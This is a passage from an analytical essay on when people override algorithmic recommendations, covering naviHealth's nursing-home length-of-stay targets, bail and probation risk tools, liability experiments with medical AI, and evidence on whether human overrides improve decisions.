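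In effect, this rule worked in one direction. Formally, a physician reviewed both requests for more care and recommendations to stop paying, but the target gave case managers a reason to worry only about stays that ran longer than predicted. Their managers could apply this pressure without opening any patient's file.

The evidence for what happened when staff went over the limit is of a different kind from the evidence for the limit itself.

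| Claim in STAT's reporting | Evidence | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| NaviHealth set targets of 3% and then under 1% | Internal documents | The 1% target uses company-wide data and is one of several measures |
| Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal | Former case managers | Reviews consider many factors, and a missed target leads supervisors to look at the reasons |
| Managers pushed back when staff tried to extend stays, and raised retraining if they did it repeatedly | Three former employees | The tool is a guide, and coverage depends on Medicare's criteria |
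| Reviewers cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, against staff advice | Internal messages from 2021 | A senior manager said the company was unaware of these complaints |

One former case manager, Amber Lynch, gave her name. She said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for missing paperwork deadlines, so her account doesn't show that the company would have fired her over the target alone. The employees who stayed anonymous feared retaliation, but their accounts are harder to check without names. Several of them found the tool helpful for understanding what a patient was likely to need but objected to how managers used it.

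UnitedHealth said it was "false" that naviHealth gives staff incentives to use a tool to deny care. It said medical directors make adverse coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria. Even if that is true, the tool could still have a lot of influence if case managers kept to its prediction and medical directors mostly approved what case managers sent them.

When employees complained that one physician reviewer kept overturning their recommendations for longer care, a supervisor told them that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." The company said it trains reviewers to read every document in a case. If the supervisor was right, the physician was reversing overrides without the information that had led to them, much like the supervisor who picks half at random.

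There were good reasons to want shorter stays, since nursing homes had long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary and many patients would rather recover at home. A target might correct for this on average but still be too short for patients such as Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. NaviHealth's tool predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on day 17. Her medical notes showed that she couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom. Records obtained by STAT show that a naviHealth medical director had cited the prediction two days before the denial. More than a year later, a federal judge ruled that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

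### Appeals as a check on the insurer

Walter's case became known because she appealed. Appeals are also a one-sided form of review, because patients contest denials and not approvals. They can reveal cases in which staff followed a prediction that was too short, which a review based on the company's own target would never find.

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for approval of care in 2023, and that patients appealed only about 12% of these denials. More than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Citing federal investigators, the newsletter also reports that 97% of appealed denials were reversed for nursing-home care that naviHealth had processed.

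The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, about two of every 1,000 patients would have appealed. The other 998 might have had equally good cases, or they might not have appealed because they agreed that they were ready to go home. The high reversal rate is a strong reason to examine a random sample of uncontested denials, but it isn't an estimate of how many of them were wrong.

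### The case against UnitedHealth

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle, is the lead plaintiff in that lawsuit, filed in Minnesota in November 2023. UnitedHealthcare had paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation. The court has dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead. UnitedHealth wrote in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, and the plaintiffs argue that software decided them instead.

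In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its post-acute care coordinators and medical directors (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The order also covers the work of the company's internal AI review board, but UnitedHealth does not have to produce the tool's source code or data. The personnel records are probably more useful than the code for learning whether case managers felt free to depart from the prediction, and they could confirm or contradict what the former employees told STAT.

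The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding is based on data rather than testimony, but it can't show how much of the increase the tool caused, because the insurer took on naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software.

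UnitedHealth says it is a "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the judge left that question for later. The company denies any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (UnitedHealth Group, 2026), filed in September. In May, Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may change, because on 1 September the judge gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and told both sides to propose changes to the remaining deadlines (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

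### Reasons to review overrides anyway

An organisation may review overrides to make decisions more consistent or to prevent wrong ones, rather than to protect its software. Without review, what happens to a person can depend on which officer handles the case, much as diversion in Virginia depended on the judge. A supervisor who reads all of an office's overrides can notice that one officer releases people whom the others would detain, and ask why. Bolt thought the checks on higher-risk visa applications seemed to protect against wrong decisions, but he also found that many managers' reviews were superficial.

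There is sometimes a good reason to review decisions in only one direction. In a hypothetical hospital, software warns nurses that a patient may have sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly. A nurse can act on the alert alone but needs a doctor's approval to dismiss it. Out of 100 alerts, nurses would like to dismiss 60, and 2 of those 60 patients have sepsis. If nurses find the rule so tiresome that they stop asking and order tests for all 60, the hospital catches 2 cases but runs 58 unnecessary tests. This is worthwhile if missing a case is more than 29 times as bad as an unnecessary test. Many people would accept that trade, though the test carries some risk for a frail patient. The rule also doesn't help patients with sepsis who trigger no alert.

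People don't agree on which mistake is worse in immigration detention or nursing-home care. An agency that reviews only releases has decided that wrongly releasing someone is worse than wrongly detaining them, and an insurer that questions only long stays has decided that a stay that is too long is worse than one that is too short. Both should have to defend that decision.

Controlling prejudice is perhaps the most appealing reason to review overrides. Review works when an officer overrides the tool against people she dislikes, but it works badly when she follows the tool against them. Suppose a tool wrongly recommends detention for 10 people from each of two groups, and the officer dislikes the second group. She checks the first group's files carefully and releases 8 people. She checks the second group's files less carefully and releases 2. A supervisor who reviews her overrides sees 10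 correct releases and has no reason to object. He doesn't see the files of the 8 people in the second group who should also have been released.

He could still find the problem if the office compared the officer's override rates for the two groups and then had someone read a sample of the cases where she agreed with the tool.

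## Why following the tool is safer for the person who decides

An officer whose supervisor reviews only her overrides has a reason to follow the tool even when she doubts it. If she overrides a correct recommendation, everyone knows the decision was hers, but she may never hear about a wrong recommendation that she followed.

### How sure she has to be

Suppose the officer thinks the tool's recommendation in her case has a probability q of being wrong. If she makes a mistake, she faces blame, trouble or a bad conscience. F is how bad this is for her if she followed the tool, and D is how bad it is if she overrode it. Overriding also takes her some effort, k, such as writing out reasons.

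expected cost of following = q × F

expected cost of overriding = (1 − q) × D + k

Overriding is the cheaper choice when q × F is larger than (1 − q) × D + k. Rearranged, she overrides only if

q > (D + k) ÷ (F + D).

If F = D = 1 and k = 0, the threshold is 0.5, so the officer overrides whenever she thinks the tool is more likely wrong than right. Now suppose her managers blame her less for mistakes she makes by following the tool and more for mistakes she makes by overriding it, so that F = 0.5 and D = 1.5, and suppose k = 0.1. The threshold rises to 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8, so she will follow a recommendation even when she is 70% sure it is wrong.

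If k is larger than F, the threshold is above 1, and she follows recommendations that she knows are wrong. An officer won't do the paperwork to prevent a needless detention if she would lose 0.1 by doing it and only 0.05 from the detention.

The chance of being overruled usually raises the threshold further. Suppose a supervisor reverses a share v of her overrides, right and wrong alike, and each reversal costs her R in embarrassment. A reversal also restores the tool's recommendation, so if that was wrong she bears F after all, and her effort was wasted. The condition becomes

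q > [D + (k + v × R) ÷ (1 − v)] ÷ (F + D).

With R = 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is 0.83 if the supervisor reverses a quarter of her overrides and 0.9 if he reverses half. If he reverses two-thirds, the threshold reaches 1 and she stops overriding. This may be one reason ICE officers' overrides rose only slightly after June 2017, when supervisors were reversing more of them.

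The result depends on the officer still minding a mistake that she corrected and her supervisor reinstated. If she regards it as his problem, a reversal protects her, and the threshold falls to 0.72 at v = 0.5. Some officers may override for that reason, to put their objection on the record and leave the supervisor with the blame.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

If an officer releases someone who then commits a crime, there is a police report, a victim and perhaps a newspaper story. If she detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out, because he was never released. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes similar imbalances in other jobs. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test might annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a lawsuit, and a manager who turns down a good applicant never sees how well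 that person would have done the job.

F and D therefore depend on what the tool recommends. Suppose the officer loses 0.5 from a needless detention, whatever the tool recommended. She loses 1 from a release that goes wrong if the tool recommended release, and 1.5 if it recommended detention. The effort k is still 0.1.

| Tool recommends | Mistake after following (F) | Mistake after overriding (D) | She overrides if q is above |
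|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | Needless detention, 0.5 | Bad release, 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Release | Bad release, 1 | Needless detention, 0.5 | 0.4 |

She needs to be twice as sure to override "detain" as to override "release". She releases people whose risk is below 20% and detains people whose risk is above 40%, whatever the tool recommends. She follows the recommendation for anyone in between.

This fits the ICE officers, who often overrode recommendations to release but almost never those to detain. But officers who simply preferred detention would have done the same. The imbalance also doesn't appear everywhere. Croydon's visa officers and the judge in Dane County went against about half of the strict advice they received.

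### When advice changes what people want to avoid

McLaughlin and Spiess model two ways a recommendation can affect an official's decision. It can give her new information, which changes her estimate of the risk. It can also change how bad a particular mistake would be for her, so that she decides differently at the same estimated risk. They call the second effect *recommendation-dependent preferences*.

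Let N be the cost of a needless detention, B the cost of a bad release, and E the extra loss from a bad release that goes against a recommendation to detain. Leaving effort aside, the official releases people whose risk is no higher than

N ÷ (N + B) without a recommendation,

N ÷ (N + B + E) after a recommendation to detain.

With the numbers above, N = 0.5, B = 1 and E = 0.5, so the limits are 33% and 25%. If she puts someone's risk at 28%, she releases them when the tool makes no recommendation but detains them when it recommends detention, even if the recommendation gives her no new information. The model can also include an extra loss for needlessly detaining someone the tool recommended releasing, but this example sets that loss at zero.

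The extra loss can come from audits and complaints, or from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the official treats the tool's recommendation as her starting point, doing worse than the tool feels like a loss and doing better feels like a gain. If she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, E is as large as B. Loss aversion could affect a judge with no line manager. Albright gives a similar explanation for bail decisions in Kentucky, that some of the blame shifts from the judge to the recommendation.

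One of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples shows how the extra loss can keep an official from using what she knows. She and the tool each have one clue, a random number between 0 and 1, and a release goes wrong if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The tool recommends detention if its number is above one half. The error rates below are for the case where a needless detention and a bad release are equally harmful.

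| How the official decides | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Alone, without a recommendation | 25% |
| Treats the recommendation purely as information | 12.5% |
| Also feels a bad release against advice as three times as bad | 14.1% |
| Dreads any mistake against the tool so much that she always follows | 25% |

In the last row, the official ignores her own clue and relies only on the tool's, and she does no better than she would have without the tool. If the tool's clue had been weaker than hers, she would have done worse.

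McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that if people follow a particular recommendation too readily, an agency should give it less often, and should sometimes give no recommendation in borderline cases. ICE's referrals to supervisors were a little like giving no recommendation, since they left the decision open. ICE cut these referrals by two-thirds in 2017.

The main model assumes that the agency and the official agree about how bad each mistake is. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that if the two disagree, pressure to follow the tool might improve decisions by the agency's standards. For instance, an official who detains too readily would release more people if she were afraid to override a recommendation to release.

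### Jurors and a dose of chemotherapy

McLaughlin and Spiess did not measure how much extra blame an override attracts. Some of the best evidence on that comes from medicine, where researchers have asked members of the public, as if they were on a jury, to judge doctors.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of about 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story. A hospital's AI system recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

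About a third of the participants failed questions that checked their understanding of the story. Excluding them left 1,356 participants, but the results were similar with everyone included.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

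| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the third rating by German doctors as 60.07, but its other statistics imply about 6.1.)

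In the 2020 experiment, participants rated a doctor 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether that dose was standard or unusual. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one added only 0.68 points. Participants were slightly harder on a doctor who refused the AI's unusual advice than on one who took it, although legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would punish doctors for taking such advice.

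In the American repeat, the AI's agreement added only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in the original study. The repeat used a slightly different question and told participants that the patient had sued, so a change in Americans' attitudes may not explain the whole drop. Among German adults, the AI's agreement added 0.30 points with the standard dose and almost nothing with the unusual one. All three groups in the repeat still thought accepting standard advice was more reasonable than rejecting it, but they rated accepting and rejecting unusual advice about equally.

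These ratings are a rough guide to F and D, because every version of the story ends in harm. They don't include q. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor who is very confident that the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, since that makes harm much less likely. Real jurors would also hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with each other.

### The bleed that the AI saw

*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes a similar experiment, led by Michael Bernstein, in which 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The percentages here come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page by AZmed, which sells radiology software.

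When the radiologist missed a brain bleed, 50.0% of participants held the radiologist liable if the AI had also missed it, compared with 72.9% if the AI had flagged it. For lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

Telling participants that half of the AI's alarms were false cut the share who held the radiologist liable for missing a bleed the AI had flagged from 72.9% to 48.8%, about the same as when the AI had missed it too. Without the error rate, people may have assumed that an alarm is nearly always right and that only a careless doctor would dismiss one. If ICE officers' managers make the same assumption, publishing a tool's error rates would lower D.

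A 2026 follow-up also used a brain bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, and 53% faulted one who read it twice. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the second reading protected the radiologist somewhat without helping the patient. It also took more time. In the threshold model, a precaution like this lowers D and raises k, so an officer who protects herself by documenting her doubts may be no more willing to override than before.

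Radiology Business also quotes the view that various biases give radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI. That is a fair reading for alarms, but these experiments only included disagreements in which the AI had raised an alarm that turned out to be right. None of them tested a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for more tests, or one who reported a problem that the AI had not flagged and turned out to be wrong. AJMC (2026), a healthcare news outlet, notes that the effect of a second reading is also unknown when the AI misses the abnormality.

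Jurors are also an imperfect stand-in for supervisors. A juror meets the doctor once, after something has gone badly wrong, while a supervisor sees the same officer's decisions for years, including many that turned out well, and may have to explain the bad ones to his own boss. The juror experiments show that outsiders blame a person more when he disagreed with a machine, but the size of the effect could be quite different inside an agency.

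### Being accountable for accuracy

Accountability doesn't always push people towards the tool. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who also ran the flight-simulator experiment on automation bias, made students answerable for different parts of their performance. Those who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions from the tool.

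*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a related result from 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Their computer aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but that difference disappeared among those the experimenters had made accountable.

The effect was weaker among professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, although pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more. Perhaps professionals already feel so accountable that an experimenter's instructions add little. Or careful pilots may simply be more likely to report feeling accountable.

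In the model, holding the officer accountable for accuracy means that she faces the same penalty for a mistake whether or not she followed the tool. If F and D are both 1 and k is 0.1, the threshold is 0.55. A higher F also gives her a reason to look for the tool's mistakes, an effect the formula leaves out because it takes her existing doubts as given. NaviHealth's targets for nursing-home stays instead held case managers accountable for how closely they followed nH Predict.

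### The moral crumple zone

Following the tool may not protect a person when the tool fails. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human, even if that person could barely control the failure. She argues that this protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

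One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained from a tank. The control room had no direct indicator of that tank's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off pumps that the safety system had started automatically. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. Managers had known about the faulty filters that set off the accident, and designers had left out the indicator, but the early coverage focused on the operators.

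Those operators had overridden an automatic system, so the blame they received fits a high D. Elish's opening case has a high F instead. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver's job was to take over in an emergency, but she had let the car drive, and she faced possible manslaughter charges when Elish wrote.

The liability experiments support part of this. Half of the mock jurors held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed even though the AI had also missed it, so agreeing with the AI reduced the blame, but much of it remained. The experiments can't test Elish's central claim that humans absorb blame belonging to someone else, because they didn't ask participants to divide responsibility among the doctor, the hospital and the company that built the system. A radiologist who can study the scan herself also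 has far more control than an operator with a missing gauge.

Doctors seem to see risk in both following and rejecting an AI's recommendation. In the interviews reported in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians worried about the legal risk of departing from a recommendation, but one also expected to be blamed for following a bad one, because "ultimately, it's still going to be the doctor". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes both risks. It also cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

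Elish's argument and the threshold model can both be right, because the officer's choice depends on the gap between F and D, not on whether F is small. An agency that blamed her equally for both kinds of mistake would treat her unfairly if she had no way to spot the tool's errors, but would encourage her to look for them if she did.

### Workload, anchoring and justified trust

People follow tools for reasons unrelated to blame. The students in Skitka's first experiment faced no penalty for disobeying the computer aid, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

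Workload is one possible explanation, since checking the gauges took attention away from the joystick. But the aid doesn't seem to have reduced the workload. Students with it found the task just as difficult, reported the same effort, and tracked the target no better than students without it. They could still have been too busy to check, as could an officer with forty files to finish. For the officer, k is the time an override takes from the next case.

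Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, can affect an officer who does not fear blame. McLaughlin and Spiess cite two studies in which people followed an algorithm's advice more closely when they saw it before making a provisional judgement than when they saw it afterwards. Fear of blame does not explain this difference well, because an outsider would blame the officer about equally for the final decision in either case.

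The tool may also deserve to be followed. If an officer has good reason to think that it is right 95% of the time and sees nothing unusual in a file, q is 0.05, and she should follow it at any threshold discussed here. Alberdi (2009) warns that the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people go along with a computer, and so lead organisations to choose remedies, such as training, that don't address some of the causes.

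Trust doesn't fully explain why the students in the flight simulator followed the aid, though. They thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time (the true figure was 94%), and they knew the gauges were never wrong. Anyone who had looked at the gauges and believed them would have disobeyed the aid when the two conflicted. A student who didn't look could reasonably have decided that an 18% chance of error didn't justify checking every instruction.

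ICE officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release, which helps distinguish some of these explanations. Officers who were busy, anchored on the recommendation or trusted the tool should have followed its recommendations to release as well as those to detain. Fear of a visible mistake could explain why they treated the two differently, and so could a preference for detention. Either would also have made officers reluctant to release anyone after ICE changed the tool.

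## Checking whether overrides improve decisions

An officer who often overrides a tool may be correcting its mistakes, or she may be replacing good recommendations with worse decisions of her own. Her override rate could be the same in both cases, so a researcher also needs to know what would have happened if the officer had followed the tool. When she detains someone the tool recommended releasing, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released.

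### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 people, and a judge detains 20 of them. Of the 80 she releases, 12 miss court or are arrested again. Whether she was right to detain the other 20 depends on how many of them would have done the same if released, which nobody can observe because they were in jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the "selective label" problem, because the outcome is known only for people the judge selected for release.

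Assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score means assuming that the judge saw nothing in the files beyond what the score captured, and whether she did is what the researcher wants to find out. Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption when they simulated what would happen if Virginia's judges always followed the tool. In this example, 15% of the released people got into trouble, so the assumption implies that 3 of the 20 detained people would have done so and that the judge detained the other 17 needlessly.

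Many courts assign cases by rota, so defendants get a judge almost by chance. Researchers call this *quasi-random assignment*. Each judge sees a similar mix of people, so researchers can use one judge's results to fill in what is missing from another's. In this invented example, the tool recommended release for everyone.

| Judge | Released | In trouble after release | Detained | Detained people who would have got into trouble |
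|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| C | 80 | 16 | 20 | 4 |

Judge A released everyone, and 20 people got into trouble. If the other judges' cases were similar, about 20 of each judge's 100 people would have got into trouble if released. Only 12 of the people Judge B released did, so the 20 she detained would include the other 8. The 20 people Judge C detained would include only 4, which is what he could expect from choosing them at random. The shortcut gives 3 for Judge B and 4 for Judge C, so it ranks the worse judge higher.

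With only 100 cases per judge, luck could easily produce differences of this size, so a real study needs far more cases. If no judge in the study releases everyone, researchers plot each judge's release rate against the share of released people who got into trouble, draw a line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The result is more trustworthy if some judges release nearly everyone, because the line doesn't have to extend far beyond the data.

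### Bail judges who did worse than the tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses this method on 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases.

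Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release. Harsh overrides (detaining someone the tool recommended releasing) were still slightly more common than lenient ones, at about 100 per 1,000 cases compared with 86, because the tool recommended release much more often. The researchers counted people as released if they paid money bail and as detained if they didn't, so some of the harsh overrides depended on whether the defendant could pay.

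A judge who is simply stricter than the tool's designers may see less trouble without being any better at spotting risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

difference = trouble rate among people the judge released − trouble rate if the tool had released the same share of people, lowest scores first

If judges had released everyone the tool recommended for release, just over 80% of defendants, an estimated 13.8% of those released would have gotten into trouble. A judge who released the same share and saw 17% of them get into trouble would be 3.2 percentage points worse than the tool.

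On average, the judges were 2.4 points worse. About 90% of them did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, though the true share for the second figure could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The later journal version by Angelova and colleagues also reports that 90% did worse than the tool and 10% did better.

The judges may even have detained safer people than they released. Of those they released, 15.9% got into trouble, but the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Judges released 83% of defendants, which would mean that only about 9% of the detained people would have got into trouble. The margin of error includes 16%, so the detained group may have been no safer than the others. Releasing everyone would still have increased the number of people who got into trouble, from about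 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

The researchers also weighted each kind of trouble by its estimated social cost, in case judges cared more about preventing serious crimes than missed court dates. By this measure, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. The city's law required judges to consider only the risk of trouble, but a sentencing judge in Virginia may also consider punishment, so a later crime there doesn't by itself show that an override was a mistake.

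### What the better judges used

The better 10% of judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for people with similar scores and records. Years of experience, sex, race and political party did not predict which judges did well, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better ones. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the results were not just luck.

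The difference seems to have come from how judges used information that the tool ignored. The written report they had on each defendant included details such as the exact charge, whether the person was homeless, and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, so meeting the defendant probably explains little of the difference.

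The weaker judges were harder on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted trouble well. They were more lenient than the better judges toward people charged with violence against an adult and people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict it. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

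Weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After they heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though such a case is almost no evidence about the next defendant. The better judges' rates barely changed.

To test more directly whether judges used outside information, the researchers trained a model to predict judges' decisions using only the facts available to the tool. They then ranked defendants by the model's predictions and estimated how much trouble would have followed if judges had released people in that order. The better judges outperformed the models of their own decisions, which suggests that they were using information the tool lacked. The weaker judges did worse than their models, so they would have made fewer mistakes by applying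 their own usual habits mechanically.

It is less clear what information helped the better judges. They beat the tool by 1.5 points on average, but the facts the researchers could code from the reports explain almost none of that advantage. These judges were also more likely to order drug treatment or supervision. If those conditions kept people out of trouble, part of the judges' advantage came from setting them rather than from choosing whom to release.

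The results also depend on the tool. Judges have better reasons to override a tool that is unnecessarily severe, as Imai and colleagues suggest the PSA may have been in Dane County.

### Federal probation

The missing-outcome problem is much smaller when everyone stays in the community. US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) for people on probation or under supervision after prison. An officer scores 15 items about a person's criminal history, work and education, substance abuse, social networks and attitudes. The total, from 0 to 18, places the person in one of four risk levels, which guide how closely the officer should supervise them.

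In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) report that officers could choose a different risk level for someone with a sex-offence conviction, a pattern of persistent violence, signs of severe mental illness, or an extensive criminal record at a young age. Officers could also make a "discretionary" override for any other reason, but had to justify it fully in writing. A supervisor had to review and approve every override.

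Among 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017, officers overrode the tool for 10.6%. Overrides for sex offences and discretionary overrides each made up just under half of the total. More than 99% of overrides raised the person's risk level. Of the low-risk people whose level they changed, officers moved 47% directly to the highest risk level.

The researchers checked whether police arrested each person again within two years. The table covers only the 27,480 people with an override.

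| Risk level | People at this level before the overrides | People at this level after the overrides | Re-arrest rate, grouped by level before | Re-arrest rate, grouped by level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12,766 | 175 | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 9,452 | 5,503 | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 5,229 | 4,801 | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 33 | 17,001 | 18.2% | 16.9% |

Excluding the 33 people at the highest level, the tool's original levels separated people fairly well by re-arrest rate. After the overrides, people at the moderate and high levels had the same re-arrest rate.

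The AUC, a common measure of prediction, is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was re-arrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who wasn't, counting ties as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The overrides lowered the AUC from 0.67 to 0.56. For sex-offence overrides it fell to 0.51, because officers put nearly all of these people at the top level, so their risk levels barely differed. Discretionary overrides lowered it less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

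Overrides are harder to test because they also change how officers treat people. If an officer correctly identifies a dangerous person and close supervision then prevents a crime, the override will look like a mistake. In *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016) found that low-risk people whom officers moved to the high level had an average of 3.1 contacts a month, compared with 1.1 for those who stayed at low risk.

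The 2020 article rejects this explanation because the overall re-arrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of levels. That argument doesn't work. Both sets cover the same people, so the overall rate would be identical however well supervision had worked.

The 2016 figures are more convincing. They show how many people were re-arrested within a year.

| Tool's original level | No override | Moved to high |
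|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |

If the officers had been right about the extra risk, closer supervision would have had to cancel it almost exactly at all three levels, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. Arrests for violent crimes followed nearly the same pattern, so the officers don't seem to have been picking out people especially likely to commit violent crimes either.

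The rare downward overrides may have been better. In the 2016 study, officers lowered 82 people from moderate or low/moderate risk by one level. About 6 of them were re-arrested, compared with about 11 expected at the usual rates for their original levels, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance. A Canadian study that Cohen and colleagues cite is less encouraging. Of its 237 overrides, 144 lowered the risk level, and the overrides still weakened prediction.

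### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The fault in Allegheny's child-welfare tool let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the score call workers saw with the score the tool should have shown. The county introduced the tool in August 2016, and the study covers decisions until December 2017.

Workers screened in 66% of all the calls that the tool labelled "mandatory screen-in", and 57% of the calls that got this label by mistake. Some of the families they investigated after a mistaken label may have needed an investigation anyway.

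Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They corrected scores that were too high mainly at the very top of the scale.

Call workers had good ways to notice the tool's mistakes. They knew what the caller had said, and they could look up the family's child welfare history in the county's records, which still showed it correctly even when the tool had counted it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would do as well.

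Social workers' later decisions also suggest that the screening workers were right. A social worker visited each family whose call was screened in and decided whether to open a case. In the same 11-to-15 band, more than half of the visited families whose scores were too low received services, compared with 15% of the others. But nobody visited the families whose calls were screened out, so the missing-outcome problem applies here too. A decision to offer services is also another official's judgement, and it doesn't prove that a child was in danger.

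A worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a call with the mandatory label, so the 66% and 57% reflect decisions by both people. The study has no separate figures for requests that supervisors refused, which makes it hard to tell what the supervisors contributed. Suppose workers asked to screen out 50 of every 100 such calls, whether or not the label was correct. If supervisors approved 34 of those 50 requests overall, but 43 of 50 where the label was wrong, the percentages would be the same, and the supervisors would deserve the credit for noticing the errors.

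### What the person knew that the tool didn't

The three results are easier to reconcile if we consider what information people had when they overrode the tool, and whether they overrode it only when it was likely to be wrong.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an override helps only when the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If an officer overrides at random, only 10% of her overrides will be right. To do better than the tool, she needs a clue that is more than nine times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones.

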